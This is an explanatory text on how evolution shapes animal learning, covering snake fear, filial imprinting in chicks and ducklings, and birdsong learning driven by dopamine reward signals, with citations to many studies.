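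Suppose, for example, that two people's expectation of a shock is 0.8 when the shocks stop. If the first person's learning rate is then 0.3, each trial without a shock leaves 70% of the expectation, so after six trials it is 0.8 × 0.7⁶, or about 0.09. If the second person's rate is 0.1, it is 0.8 × 0.9⁶, or about 0.43. The second person would still be wary, even though both had learned the fear equally fast.

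On this account, people are slow to give up any association with something that matters to them, such as a snake or a baby. Only one of Stussi's four experiments used snakes, and the other three used angry faces as the threat. The snake experiment is also one of the 11 positive tests in Del Giudice's count, so it does not add independent support for a special fear of snakes.

### Attention instead of fear

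If people learn to fear snakes in much the same way as anything else, some other bias could still explain why snake phobias are common. Heyes, Chater and Dwyer (2020), in *Sinking In*, argue that evolution has mostly changed what animals notice and how they act, rather than the central mechanisms of learning. On their view, snakes attract attention without any learning, which gives people more chances to connect them with something frightening.

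Suppose a walker who gets a fright notices a nearby snake nine times out of ten but a nearby flower only three times out of ten. Even if the walker learns equally well about both, they will have three times as many chances to learn to fear the snake.

Heyes and colleagues use an analogy with the body to explain why evolution would change attention more easily than learning. Jaws and teeth differ greatly between species with different diets, but the internal digestive organs are much more alike, because changing one part of a closely connected system is likely to disrupt the others. The learning system may be like the digestive organs, since an animal uses it for many purposes besides avoiding snakes.

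Heyes and colleagues extend the argument to the evolved flies and the rats with taste aversions. Flies from populations where color was the reliable cue might have come to pay more attention to color without any change in how they learn. Heyes and colleagues also dispute the usual reading of Garcia and Koelling's experiment. In some later studies, rats connected sickness with sights or other cues besides flavor, but they showed it by moving less or avoiding a place, which a researcher who measured only drinking would miss. Heyes and colleagues acknowledge that such studies weaken the case for specialized learning but do not prove that it never evolved.

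Infants have had less time to learn about snakes, so studying them can help separate attention from fear. Vanessa LoBue and Judy DeLoache found that babies looked longer at films of snakes when they heard a frightened voice than when they heard a happy one. Babies might be ready to connect snakes with fear, although they can look longer at something without fearing it. LoBue later helped measure babies' heart rates, which tend to slow when they pay close attention. Sotala (2020), in *Attention to snakes not fear of snakes*, quotes Heyes and colleagues' summary of the result. Between six and nine months of age, infants' heart rates dropped more when they watched snakes than when they watched elephants, which points to interest rather than alarm.

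Older children and adults are quick to find snakes in a crowded picture. *Do Spiders Ride on the Fear of Scorpions* describes an experiment in which people picked out snakes and spiders faster than mushrooms from among pictures of fruit. When there were more pictures or less time to look, they also found snakes faster than spiders.

In 2013 Quan Van Le, Lynne Isbell and colleagues recorded from neurons in the macaque *pulvinar*, a part of the thalamus that helps direct visual attention. They showed the monkeys pictures of snakes, angry monkey faces, monkey hands and geometric shapes. Some neurons responded faster and more strongly to snakes than to the other pictures. This is good evidence that monkeys detect snakes rapidly, but it does not show that they fear them. The pictures also included no animals other than snakes and monkeys, so it is unclear how specific the response was to snakes.

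Isbell's more ambitious theory is that the need to detect snakes drove much of the evolution of primate vision. The pulvinar recordings are consistent with this theory but cannot show why the neurons evolved.

### What would have to be innate

The brain must have some way to pick out a snake before the animal has learned what one is, whether evolution supplied a readiness to fear snakes or only a tendency to notice them. Cook and Mineka considered whether monkeys have a complete innate picture of a snake or respond to a few general qualities that dangerous animals share. Other researchers had found that people tend to fear an animal more if they think it is slimy, ugly, fast or unpredictable. But the toys on the tapes were neither slimy nor fast, and the monkeys had never met the real animals. This is evidence against the idea that monkeys rely on those particular qualities, but it doesn't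 show that they have a complete innate picture of a snake.

A simple visual feature is a more plausible cue. Isbell and Etting (2016), in *Scales drive detection, attention, and memory of snakes in wild vervet monkeys*, identify scales as an important cue. LoBue and DeLoache likewise concluded that children and adults detect snakes by their simple features. Scales or a winding shape could serve as a proxy, much as a growing dark disk does for a mouse. A response to scales might also explain why monkeys learned to fear a toy crocodile.

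The views differ over what that cue is connected to. If the fear itself were innate, the sight of a snake would be enough to produce it, and the laboratory monkeys of 1980 should have been afraid. If Öhman and Mineka are right, the cue engages fear learning especially readily, so seeing one frightened companion can be enough to create a lasting fear of snakes. If Heyes and colleagues are right, only the attention bias is innate, and the fear comes from an ordinary learning system.

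The human evidence favors the attention view, or at least gives little reason to expect a strong bias in learning. The monkey evidence is harder to explain that way. If snakes only attracted more attention than flowers, monkeys should also have learned faster about snakes when snakes signaled food, and they did not. The attention view could still be right if snakes hold a monkey's attention mainly when there are signs of danger, such as a companion's terror. Cook and Mineka could not check this, because the television screen blocked their view of the observer monkeys, and they did not systematically record where the monkeys looked.

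## Imprinting in chicks and ducklings

It is hard to tell whether evolution has changed what monkeys notice about snakes or how they learn about them. The two are easier to separate in newly hatched chicks, because damage to one small region of a chick's brain removes most of what it has learned about its mother but leaves its unlearned bias toward things that look like her.

A chick depends on a hen for warmth and protection, so it has to stay near her. It learns to recognize her through *filial imprinting*, the kind that normally attaches a young bird to a parent. As McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, describes it, the chick follows a conspicuous object, learns its features, and then directs its social behavior mainly toward that object. The chick needs no reward, only exposure. (Early experience can also influence a bird's later choice of mate, and some birds learn the look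 of their own eggs and young.)

In a typical experiment, chicks hatch in the dark. A researcher puts each one in a running wheel facing a rotating, lit red box or blue cylinder, and later tests it with both objects. The usual measure is

preference score = approach toward the familiar object ÷ total approach × 100.

McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, reports that a chick that spends 15 minutes with a box or a cylinder prefers that object for at least two days. The preference score is the percentage of the chick's running distance that is toward the familiar object. A chick that runs 40 meters toward a familiar box and 10 toward the cylinder scores 80, and a chick with no preference scores 50. An hour of exposure produces about the same score, but the preference is then more resistant to change if the chick encounters the other object the next day.

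Early in imprinting, chicks briefly prefer something slightly new. In one experiment, chicks saw a red or a yellow object and could then press a pedal to see either color. After 15 minutes with the object they pressed for the new color, but after an hour they chose the familiar one. Patrick Bateson suggested that this preference helps a chick get to know its mother from several angles. Chicks also seem to group views that they see close together in time. When researchers rapidly alternated the side and back views of a model hen, chicks later took longer to learn to tell the two views apart.

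### The sensitive period and the return of the first attachment

Chicks imprint most readily in the first few days after hatching. Thyroid hormone, which peaks around hatching, helps control this sensitive period. Injecting the active form extends the period by several days, though not beyond about ten days after hatching.

Imprinting also helps end the sensitive period. Once a chick is attached to one object, it avoids others and so has little chance to learn about them. But it can still learn. Salzen and Meyer let chicks imprint on a green or blue ball and then kept them with a ball of the other color. After enough time, the chicks preferred the second ball.

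The first attachment tends to come back, however. Another group of researchers repeated the reversal, then isolated the chicks for three days and found that they preferred the first object again. In 1990, Bolhuis and Bateson varied which object came first and found that the preference for the first object eventually returned in either case. This ruled out the possibility that the chicks had forgotten both objects and fallen back on an unlearned liking for one of them. The second attachment had overridden the first memory without erasing it.

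How long an attachment lasts also depends on the object. In *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, Lemaire, Rucco and colleagues (2021) tracked 128 chicks for six days in arenas with a screen at each end. The chicks first saw either a blue cube or a green hourglass. Earlier work had shown that chicks tend to respond more strongly to blue. After one day of exposure, chicks that had seen the blue cube spent a steady 62% of their time near it when the alternative was the green hourglass. Those that had seen the green hourglass began at 65% but had no preference two days later. After three days of exposure, chicks had a stable preference of 69% on average, whichever object they had seen.

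In another experiment, chicks spent one day with the blue cube or the green hourglass and then two days with a pink cylinder. All 17 chicks from the blue group still preferred the cube to the hourglass, which they had never seen. Only 2 of the 16 chicks from the green group preferred the hourglass, and 8 preferred the unfamiliar cube. When other chicks trained the same way chose between their first object and the pink cylinder, they spent 63% of their time near the cylinder. These tests began immediately after the two days with the cylinder, so they do not show whether the first preference would have returned later.

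A natural object holds a chick's attachment better than an artificial one. In *The power of innate*, Cherepov, Tiunova and Anokhin (2022) exposed chicks to either a red box or a stuffed jungle fowl, a bird that resembles the chicken's wild ancestor. Ten minutes after training, the preference for the box was stronger than that for the fowl. By the next day, the preference for the fowl had held steady, and the preference for the box had weakened to the same level. Some chicks then had a session with the other object. A day later, those that had started with the fowl again preferred it, with a score of 67, while those that had started with the box scored 48, which indicates no preference.

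### What attracts a chick that has seen nothing

The stuffed fowl has an advantage because chicks approach it even if they have never seen anything like it. Researchers took a model fowl apart and showed dark-reared chicks the pieces in different arrangements. The chicks responded to the head and neck, and later experiments narrowed this down to the arrangement of the eyes and beak. Naive chicks will also approach a stuffed duck, or even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator, so the attraction is not specific to chickens.

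Chicks' preference for an intact hen is also fairly weak. In studies that paired a stuffed hen with a scrambled one, the average preference for the intact hen ranged from 59% to 73%, and some chicks preferred the scrambled version.

This predisposition does not appear in chicks that sit undisturbed in a dark incubator. To develop it, chicks need some stimulation between about 10 and 40 hours after hatching. Almost any kind works, such as handling, plain light, or a few hours of rhythmic music. None of these could teach a chick what a head looks like, so the predisposition is innate in the sense used here. McCabe suggests that in nature the mild stress of being alone would trigger it, at a time when the chick needs to find company.

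Chicks are also drawn to the way animals move. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, filmed a walking hen, marked 13 points on its body, and showed chicks only the moving points of light. They tested 765 chicks that had hatched in darkness, giving each one six-minute trial in a runway with a different animation at each end.

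The chicks preferred the walking hen to points that moved at random and to a hen-shaped set of points that rotated as a solid object. But they showed no preference between the walking hen and a scrambled version, in which each point kept its motion but started from a different position. They also liked a walking cat, a predator of chicks, as much as a hen. They seem to have been attracted to *semi-rigid* motion, in which some points, such as two on the same leg, stay a fixed distance apart while their distance from other points changes, as happens when almost any vertebrate walks.

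The face-like arrangement and the semi-rigid motion are both proxy cues for the chick's mother. Other animals, such as polecats, have them too, but a chick beside its nest is much more likely to meet a hen.

This division between innate bias and learning fits the conditions under which learning should evolve. Hens have always had two eyes above a beak, so an inherited response to that pattern stays useful. Plumage and markings differ from one mother to the next, but a chick can learn them reliably because its mother is usually the first large moving thing it sees. McCabe adds that there may be a limit to how exact a picture can develop in the brain before it receives any visual input.

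### Where the learning happens

A region near the top of the forebrain, the *intermediate and medial mesopallium* (IMM), helps the chick learn to recognize a particular object. Researchers found it by measuring how much new RNA different parts of the brain made during imprinting. Chicks that had learned more made more RNA in the IMM.

Removing the IMM from both sides of the brain before training prevents chicks from imprinting on an artificial object. The chicks can still learn to tell two objects apart in other tasks, so they are not blind or generally unable to learn. Researchers discovered the predisposition by comparing several lesion experiments. The damage eliminated preferences for a colored box or cylinder but only weakened the preference for a stuffed fowl. Chicks without an IMM were still attracted to the fowl, but they lacked what intact chicks learn about it.

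Two further results support the separation. DSP4, a toxin that depletes the signaling chemical noradrenaline, impairs imprinting but does not abolish the predisposition. After more than three hours with a stuffed fowl, chicks can normally tell it from a similar one, but chicks without the IMM cannot. The predisposition alone therefore guides a chick to a hen, but not specifically to its own mother.

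Researchers have also come close to creating a memory by stimulating the IMM directly. They gave chicks electrical pulses there for a total of five hours, at either 1.5 or 4.5 pulses per second. When the chicks later saw lights flashing at the two rates, they approached the light that matched the pulses they had received. Stimulating two other visual areas of the forebrain had no such effect.

After normal training, more neurons in the IMM respond to the familiar object. This activity is a learned representation, a pattern formed by experience that stands for one thing, and it takes time to stabilize. In one experiment, some chicks could rest in the dark from five to eleven hours after training began, while others had their wheel turned every half hour, which kept them from sleeping for long. The rested chicks later scored 85 for preference, and their neurons responded about twice as strongly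 to the familiar object as they had soon after training. The disturbed chicks scored 56 and showed no such increase, even though they could rest later.

The memory is also stored outside the IMM. If the right side of the IMM is intact, another part of the brain can support the memory by the next day, though nobody has yet located that part.

Bateson and Gabriel Horn built a computer model in 1994 to show how the predisposition and the learning could work together. The first of its three layers detects features such as size, shape and color. The middle layer contains recognition units that don't represent anything at first, and the last layer controls whether the chick approaches or withdraws. A connection between two units gets stronger when both are active together. When the simulated chick sees an object, the recognition unit that happens to be most active takes over the input and suppresses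 the others.

The model also has direct connections from the first layer to the last, which can produce an innate approach response. If they make the chick approach a hen, the recognition unit for the hen and the approach unit are active at the same time, and the connection between them strengthens. The genome therefore doesn't need to specify which unit will represent the mother, and it could be a different one in every chick.

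The model reproduces many results, including a sensitive period that imprinting itself ends, but it is too simple. Its learning rule suggests that the response to a familiar object should grow steadily, whereas in the real IMM the number of responsive neurons rises during training, falls, and rises again by the next day.

### Face-selective neurons in chicks but no face regions in monkeys

If a naive chick prefers a face-like pattern, its brain must be able to detect one. In *Innate face-selectivity in the brain of young domestic chicks*, Kobylkov, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that do this in six chicks that had never seen a face. The chicks hatched in darkness and lived alone in cages with nonreflective walls, and everyone who fed or handled them wore a black mask.

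When the chicks were 8 to 12 days old, the researchers showed them a head outline with three dark dots, two for the eyes and one below for the beak. They also showed them the same dots upside down, in a line, or with some missing. Of 540 neurons in a forebrain area that processes several senses, 43 responded differently to the upright face than to any other pattern, and most of these responded more strongly to it. They also responded less when the eyes were shifted to one side.

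Kobylkov and colleagues estimate that chance would produce about 20 such neurons, so up to half of the 43 could be false positives. However, a computer program that used the activity of all the recorded neurons picked out the upright face from 11 patterns 24% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. This is good evidence that the chicks' brains contained information about the face-like arrangement, but it does not show that these neurons cause the preference. The neurons may receive the information from an older part of the brain. The researchers also didn't test real faces or everyday objects.

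Monkeys raised without seeing faces gave a different result. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes an experiment in which researchers wore masks while raising macaques from birth, so the monkeys saw their hands and bodies but not their faces. Dividers kept the monkeys from seeing one another. After a year, brain scans showed the usual regions that respond to hands, bodies and scenes, but none for faces. Even when the monkeys saw faces later, their face regions never became as strong as those in normal monkeys.

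The two results are compatible if a rough face detector is innate and the face regions of the monkey's cortex develop through experience. The methods could also account for the different results. A brain scan averages over many cells and could miss a scattered 8% of them. The monkeys' year without faces may also have damaged a system present at birth, whereas the chicks went without faces for only about a week.

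Some of the monkey researchers think an innate face detector is unnecessary. They argue that a newborn monkey's cortex has only a rough map of simple visual properties, such as curvature, and that the part suited to faces later specializes in them. This could be right about monkeys, but it does not work well for the chicks, whose neurons distinguished an upright face from an inverted one with the same brightness and almost the same fine and coarse detail.

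The evidence from monkeys is also inconclusive. *Face detection mechanisms* (2024), a review from the laboratory that recorded from the chicks, notes that the macaques raised without seeing faces showed no interest in them. But *Face processing in animal models* describes Japanese macaques that saw no faces for several months and still preferred them. Those monkeys liked human and monkey faces equally until they had seen one kind, which they then came to prefer. Similarly, a chick approaches any animal with a head and then learns to recognize one hen.

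### Differences between breeds

Predispositions can also vary within a species. In *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli*, Versace, Fracasso and colleagues (2017) compared 91 chicks from three Italian breeds, the Padovana, the Polverara and the Robusta maculata. The breeds had lived on the same farm under the same conditions but had not interbred for at least 18 years. Each chick hatched in darkness and then spent half an hour in a running wheel between a stuffed hen and a scrambled one.

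For the first five minutes, chicks of all three breeds preferred the intact hen, with no significant difference between breeds. By 10 to 15 minutes, the Padovana and Robusta chicks had begun to explore the scrambled hen, while the Polverara chicks kept their original preference. Activity alone doesn't explain this, because Robusta and Padovana chicks differed greatly in the distance they ran but not in their preference for the intact hen.

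Versace and colleagues suggest that the breeds differ in how they react when a "mother" does not respond, or in how strongly they seek novelty. The chicks had no visual experience before the test, so the difference must come from something they inherited or received in the egg. Genes are the most likely source, but hens of different breeds may also supply their eggs with different amounts of hormones. The breeds hardly differed in their initial attraction to a hen, which is the more clearly innate part of the behavior, so most of the variation a breeder could select is in what chicks do after the first few minutes.

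### What a duckling hears in the egg

*Mechanisms of avian imprinting* points out that most research on imprinting has dealt with vision. Young birds also learn sounds, and they can start before hatching. A mallard hen calls her ducklings out of the nest soon after they hatch. Ducklings from eggs incubated in isolation prefer her call to those of other species, although they have never heard it. The preference therefore looks innate by the standards of a deprivation experiment.

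The American psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb noticed that ducklings begin to make sounds while still in the egg and wondered whether hearing themselves mattered. He prevented some embryos from vocalizing. *Developmental and dynamic systems* reports that these ducklings did not prefer the mallard call after hatching. If they had heard a chicken's call in the egg instead, they preferred that call. Ducklings that can hear themselves are much harder to influence, and it takes 11 to 30 hours of a chicken's call to disrupt their normal preference.

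Gottlieb (1982), in *Development of species identification in ducklings*, found that ducklings develop a preference for the mallard call only if, as embryos, they hear their own kind of contact call at four notes per second.

The preference is innate with respect to the mother's call, which the duckling doesn't need to hear, but not with respect to the duckling's own voice. This supports Lehrman's objection to the word "innate", because a duckling isolated in the egg could still hear itself. But it doesn't refute Lorenz. Nearly every mallard embryo hears itself and its siblings, so the preference could evolve to depend on those sounds as safely as on a gene.

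Sounds heard in the egg can also affect chickens, according to *Exposure to calls before hatching affects the post-hatching behaviour of domestic chickens*. A similar explanation for the visual predispositions is harder to imagine, since a chick in a dark incubator cannot see its own face.

Ducklings also need other experiences before they imprint normally on the sight of a hen. Lickliter and Gottlieb (1985), in *Social interaction with siblings is necessary for visual imprinting*, let day-old mallard ducklings follow a stuffed mallard hen for half an hour. Over the next two days, the ducklings preferred her to a stuffed hen of another duck species, the redhead, only if they had lived with other mallard ducklings. Living with chicks or muscovy ducklings did not help. Dyer, Lickliter and Gottlieb (1989), in *Maternal and peer imprinting in mallard ducklings*, found that ducklings also had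 to actively follow the stuffed mallard, not just live with her.

### When there is no hen

The proxy cues make a chick more likely to learn about a hen, but it can still learn about something else. Goslings that Lorenz hatched and raised followed him as if he were a goose. Researchers now rely on this flexibility. For *Distinct early-life mechanisms of quantity discrimination in domestic chicks*, they housed each newly hatched chick with seven red plastic balls hanging from threads. After a day, the chicks were strongly motivated to rejoin the balls, so researchers could test whether the chicks distinguished a larger group from a smaller one. *Novel object recognition in the dorsomedial and ventral hippocampus* describes keeping a chick with a red cylinder as its only companion, and calls this standard practice.

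In these cases the chick's brain is working normally. The chick forms a representation of the most conspicuous object nearby and becomes attached to it, as it would to a hen. The genome does not encode a requirement that the object be a hen, because in nature a hen was almost always beside the nest.

The predisposition can partly correct such a mistake. A chick's attachment to a box weakens when a stuffed fowl appears, whereas it is hard to shift a chick's attachment from a live hen to an artificial object. Chicks also lose some of their preference for a box after nine hours with other chicks. But the correction happens only if the chick encounters something more like a hen, which a chick caged alone with plastic balls does not.

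## Song learning in birds

A young songbird must memorize a song and then learn to sing it, whereas a chick that imprints on a hen only has to recognize her. The songbird practices for weeks or months, comparing its own song with the one it memorized, and can improve without being rewarded by another animal.

The ability to learn vocal sounds evolved in only three orders of birds, according to Derégnaucourt, Le Maguer and Geberzahn (2026) in *Variation in song structure does not predict associative learning performance in zebra finches*. These are the parrots, the hummingbirds and the passerines, or perching birds, which include songbirds.

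### Memorizing, then practicing

Much of the laboratory work uses the zebra finch, a small Australian songbird in which only the males sing. A young male usually memorizes the song of an adult tutor, often his father, by about 35 days of age. He begins to babble at about day 30. *Statistical learning in songbirds* describes how his early sounds vary widely in length and pitch and don't fall into types. At about day 50 the sounds start to cluster, and the clusters gradually become distinct syllables, which are bursts of sound with silence between them. By day 90 to 100 he has sung about a million syllables. He then keeps the same song for life.

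The two stages of song learning, listening and practicing, overlap in zebra finches but are months apart in white-crowned sparrows, a North American species. A young sparrow hears adults sing during its first summer and does most of its practicing the following winter and spring, so it has to work from memory.

### Raising sparrows without a tutor

White-crowned sparrows around San Francisco Bay sing in local dialects. In the 1960s the ethologist Peter Marler and his colleague Miwako Tamura took nestlings from several dialect areas and raised them where they could not hear adults. The isolated birds all developed much the same simple song, which had some features of the species' normal song, such as sustained whistles, but no dialect.

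Other young sparrows heard recordings of a white-crowned sparrow when they were between about 10 and 50 days old. They later sang that bird's dialect, even if their parents had sung a different one. Recordings of other species didn't have this effect, nor did recordings of their own species played after about day 50.

The young birds therefore had some way to pick out their own species' song before they had learned it. Marler and Susan Peters looked for the cue by cutting up recordings of swamp sparrows and song sparrows, which often live within earshot of each other, and rearranging the syllables. Young swamp sparrows copied swamp sparrow syllables in either species' rhythm and ignored song sparrow syllables. Song sparrows paid more attention to how the syllables were arranged. White-crowned sparrows seem to recognize a suitable tutor by the whistle that opens their song. Marler and Jill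 Soha later got them to copy phrases from other species by putting that whistle first.

Experiments with recorded songs made young white-crowned sparrows look more selective than they are. In the 1980s, Luis Baptista and Lewis Petrinovich gave the sparrows live tutors they could see and interact with. Birds older than 50 days learned from these tutors, and some learned the song of the strawberry finch, an unrelated Asian species. *Learning is enhanced by tailoring instruction to individual genetic differences* (Mets and Brainard, 2019) states that many songbirds can learn parts of another species' song but favor their own when they hear both.

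### Birds that cannot hear themselves

In 1965 Masakazu Konishi reported that white-crowned sparrows deafened after hearing adult song, but before starting to practice, later sing a rough, unstable song with no trace of the dialect they heard. Sparrows deafened after their song has become fixed keep singing it largely as before, at least for a long time.

| Bird | Hears adults | Hears itself practice | Adult song |
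|---|---|---|---|
| White-crowned sparrow | yes | yes | normal, with a dialect |
| White-crowned sparrow | no | yes | simple, with some features of the species |
| White-crowned sparrow | yes | no | rough and unstable |
| Eastern phoebe | no | no | normal |

The phoebe is a passerine but belongs to a different branch from the songbirds. Donald Kroodsma and Konishi found in 1991 that phoebes deafened when young still developed normal songs. The song is short and simple, and phoebes can evidently develop it without copying other birds or hearing themselves. Chickens also crow without a tutor. When Evan Balaban and colleagues transplanted brain tissue from quail embryos into chicken embryos, some of the chicks crowed in a quail-like pattern. The chicks had no quail to copy, so the pattern must have depended on how the transplanted tissue developed.

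### The song template

Konishi and Marler explained the sparrow results with a *song template*, an internal standard with which a bird compares its own voice. In their account, a young bird starts with a crude template, and hearing a tutor adds the detail. An isolated sparrow has only the crude template to match, so its song is simple. A deaf sparrow cannot match its voice to any template, which would explain why its song is even worse.

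The innate part of the template differs between species. Swamp sparrows favor certain types of note. Song sparrows also favor a certain arrangement of notes, and Bengalese finches favor a certain tempo. A bird copies the particular syllables, and usually their order, from its tutor, but some species copy much less. American robins and gray catbirds invent much of their song in every generation, according to *The Role of the Learner in the Cultural Evolution of Vocalizations* (Chopoorian, Pichkar and Creanza, 2021).

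The term "template" covers two functions, which the same mechanism need not perform. A template guides which song a bird memorizes, and it gives the bird a standard to practice against. The deafening experiments are evidence only about practice, and they don't prove that an isolated bird has a stored standard. An isolated bird's song might be simple because some sounds are easier to produce, and the bird might need hearing only to control them.

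### From isolate song back to normal song

If every zebra finch copied its tutor exactly, an abnormal song would pass unchanged from one generation to the next. Fehér, Wang and colleagues tested this in *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch* (2009). They used males that had never heard another male sing as the first tutors, and their pupils then tutored the next generation.

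These males were raised by their mothers from day 7 to day 29 and then lived alone until at least day 120. Compared with 52 normal males, the 17 isolates sang noisier notes in a more irregular rhythm. They held some syllables extremely long and repeated others as if stuttering. The researchers then put each young male in a soundproof chamber with an isolate as his only tutor. When some of these pupils grew up, they tutored unrelated young males, and so on for up to five generations.

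The pupils copied nearly all of their tutors' syllables but changed the abnormal ones. They matched the length of syllables shorter than 230 milliseconds almost perfectly and shortened longer ones. One pupil cut a 367-millisecond syllable to 243 milliseconds. In normal song, the middle half of syllables last between 67 and 180 milliseconds. If one syllable made up most of the tutor's song, the pupil reduced its share to 20–30%, which is within the normal range.

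Fehér and colleagues condensed many measurements into one score for each aspect of song. The table shows the average scores, which can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Aspect of song | Isolates | First pupils | Later pupils | Normal males |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound quality | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 | −0.4 |
| How long a sound stays the same | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.02 | −0.3 |
| Rhythm | 4.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 | −2 |

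By the third or fourth generation, the songs were close to normal. Later pupils no longer differed significantly from normal males in sound quality, but they still did in the other two measures. The study included only 13 first-generation pupils and 8 later ones.

The researchers also started a colony with one isolate male and three unrelated females in a soundproof chamber. The males' songs again approached normal over a few generations, and this time rhythm progressed furthest. A single colony is weaker evidence, but it shows that the result does not depend on keeping birds in pairs. The experiment with pairs already showed that females' reactions are not necessary.

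A simple model explains how a small bias can have this effect. Suppose that

pupil's song = *c* × tutor's song + a contribution that does not depend on the tutor,

where *c* measures how faithfully pupils copy. If *c* is 1 and errors are random, songs drift without limit. If *c* is less than 1, each generation keeps only a fraction *c* of the previous one's distance from the song toward which the bias pulls. With *c* at 0.5, three generations would leave 0.5³, or an eighth, of the original distance. Fehér and colleagues estimated *c* at 0.86 for sound quality, which would mean a slower return than the table shows, but an estimate from 13 pupils is rough.

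The normal song in these lines emerged because each pupil made a small correction to the song it learned and passed the result on. No single bird's genome or experience produced it, since isolates did not sing it and their pupils could not have copied it from them. This suggests that an innate bias can be too weak to give one bird a normal song but still keep a whole population's song within limits.

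### When genes matter less

Young birds of one species can also differ in their biases. In *Genetic variation interacts with experience to determine interindividual differences in learned song*, David Mets and Michael Brainard studied song tempo in Bengalese finches. They moved eggs soon after laying so that chicks never heard their fathers, then taught the young males with computer-generated songs at various tempos. UCSF's *Social Interactions Override Genetics When Birds Learn New Songs* (2017) reports the results, along with those for other young males taught by an unrelated live tutor.

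| Tutor | Variation in tempo explained by the father's song | Variation explained by the tutor's song |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 55% | 21% |
| Live male | 16% | 53% |

The heritability of song tempo depended on the quality of the teaching. Birds tutored by a computer sang at close to the tempo of a father they had never heard, while birds with a live tutor mostly adopted the tutor's tempo.

Mets and Brainard (2019) asked whether birds learn better from a song that suits their inherited tempo. They first compared 45 young birds raised by their own parents with 52 fostered in the same eight nests. The parents' own offspring copied the resident male's song better, but he might have treated his own young differently. The researchers therefore played computer-generated songs to 28 birds from three families, one slow-singing, one medium and one fast. The songs had 6.5, 8.5 or 10.5 syllables per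 second and differed only in the gaps between syllables.

Birds from each family copied syllables best when the tutor song's tempo suited their family. How that tempo compared with the father's (slower, similar or faster) explained 39.8% of the variation in how well birds learned, while family alone explained 4.1% and the tutor's tempo alone explained 0.28%. Birds from the slow-singing family seemed to be poor learners on average, but with slow songs they learned at least as well as birds from the fast-singing family did with fast songs.

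The 28 birds were spread over nine combinations of family and tempo, so each group was tiny, and the effect may not extend to other finches. In *Balanced imitation sustains song culture in zebra finches*, Tchernichovski, Eisenberg-Edidin and Jarvis (2021) studied 160 pairs of tutors and pupils and found that fostered pupils copied their tutors' songs as accurately as the tutors' own sons did. Pupils improvised more if their tutor's song had little variety.

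### How a bird scores its own singing

A young bird practicing alone gets no food for a good syllable, so its brain must compare the sound it makes with the song it remembers and strengthen whatever produced the better match. *Correctness is its own reward* calls this an internal *reward function*, meaning a rule that determines which events strengthen the behavior that led to them.

Dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release, seems to carry the score. In mammals, dopamine neurons become more active when a reward is better than expected and less active when it is worse. Songbirds have dopamine neurons that connect to Area X, a region specialized for song. Area X is part of the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that help animals learn actions. In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues recorded from these neurons in zebra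 finches while playing a distorting sound over certain syllables. The neurons became less active after a distorted syllable. When a distortion was likely but did not come, they became more active at the moment it would have occurred.

Those experiments used artificially distorted sound and birds that already knew their songs. Two studies published together in *Nature* in 2025 looked at young males during normal practice. In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) followed six males. The birds were raised by their parents until about day 47, by which time they had probably memorized a song, and then lived alone. From day 61 to day 100, the researchers recorded each bird's singing and measured dopamine in Area X with a fluorescent sensor.

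They tracked 25 syllables and described each rendition with 124 acoustic measurements. To score a rendition, they measured how far it was from the bird's own adult version of that syllable, and compared this with its recent attempts:

relative quality = average distance of the previous 11 renditions − distance of this one.

Suppose a bird's last 11 attempts averaged 10 units from the adult version, and its next attempt is 8 units away. That attempt has a relative quality of +2. If the bird made the same attempt two weeks later, when the average had fallen to 6, its relative quality would be −2.

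Dopamine tracked how well a bird sang a syllable relative to its recent attempts. For each syllable, Kasdin and colleagues compared the best and worst tenths of renditions by relative quality. Dopamine rose significantly after the best ones for 24 of the 25 syllables and fell after the worst ones for all 25. The response came about a quarter of a second after the syllable began. Relative quality fitted the data better than distance from a fixed goal, so the signal resembles the reward signal in mammals.

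Dopamine levels also predicted how the song would change. When renditions with a certain sound came with more dopamine, the bird's singing tended to move toward that sound over the next several hundred renditions that day.

One weakness is that the researchers measured distance from the song the bird eventually sang, not the one it had memorized. But they found that when a bird was adding an element of its tutor's syllable to its own, renditions that contained the element came with more dopamine. The recordings alone can't show that dopamine caused the improvement.

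The second *Nature* study, from Duke University, used a different measure, how mature each syllable sounded. Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (2025) describes young males practicing alone in soundproof rooms. Qi (2024), in *Dopamine Dynamics Drive Birdsong Learning*, explains that one computer program reduced a 128-by-128-pixel image of each syllable to 32 numbers, and a second learned to estimate the bird's age from those numbers. A syllable sung on day 75 that sounded typical of day 80 would be more mature than the bird's average at that age. Dopamine was higher during the most mature-sounding tenth of renditions than during the least mature-sounding tenth.

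To test whether learning needs dopamine, Qi also used a drug to block one type of dopamine receptor in the song region of the basal ganglia. Young males sang just as much but improved more slowly. Blocking receptors for acetylcholine, another signaling chemical, slowed learning too, but only dopamine varied with the quality of the singing. An *Author Correction* to the published study concerns the data on how dopamine relates to the length and loudness of syllables, not the main result.

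Earlier experiments that Qi reviews support a causal role for dopamine. When researchers destroyed the dopamine neurons that connect to this region, young males did not come to sound more like their tutors. When researchers raised dopamine each time an adult sang a syllable at a certain pitch, the bird came to sing that pitch more often, and when they lowered dopamine, it sang that pitch less often. Nobody had yet controlled dopamine for single syllables in young birds, and Kasdin and colleagues name this as the next test.

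### How the score changes the song

Qi describes Michale Fee and Jesse Goldberg's model of how the learning could work. In this model, a brain region called HVC signals which moment of the song the bird has reached. Another region, LMAN, makes the singing vary, so a syllable comes out slightly higher one time and slightly lower the next. Both connect to the same neurons in Area X. When both signals arrive together, they leave a temporary mark on the connection from HVC. If dopamine then rises, the marked connection strengthens, and the bird is more likely to repeat that variation at that moment. If dopamine falls, the connection weakens.

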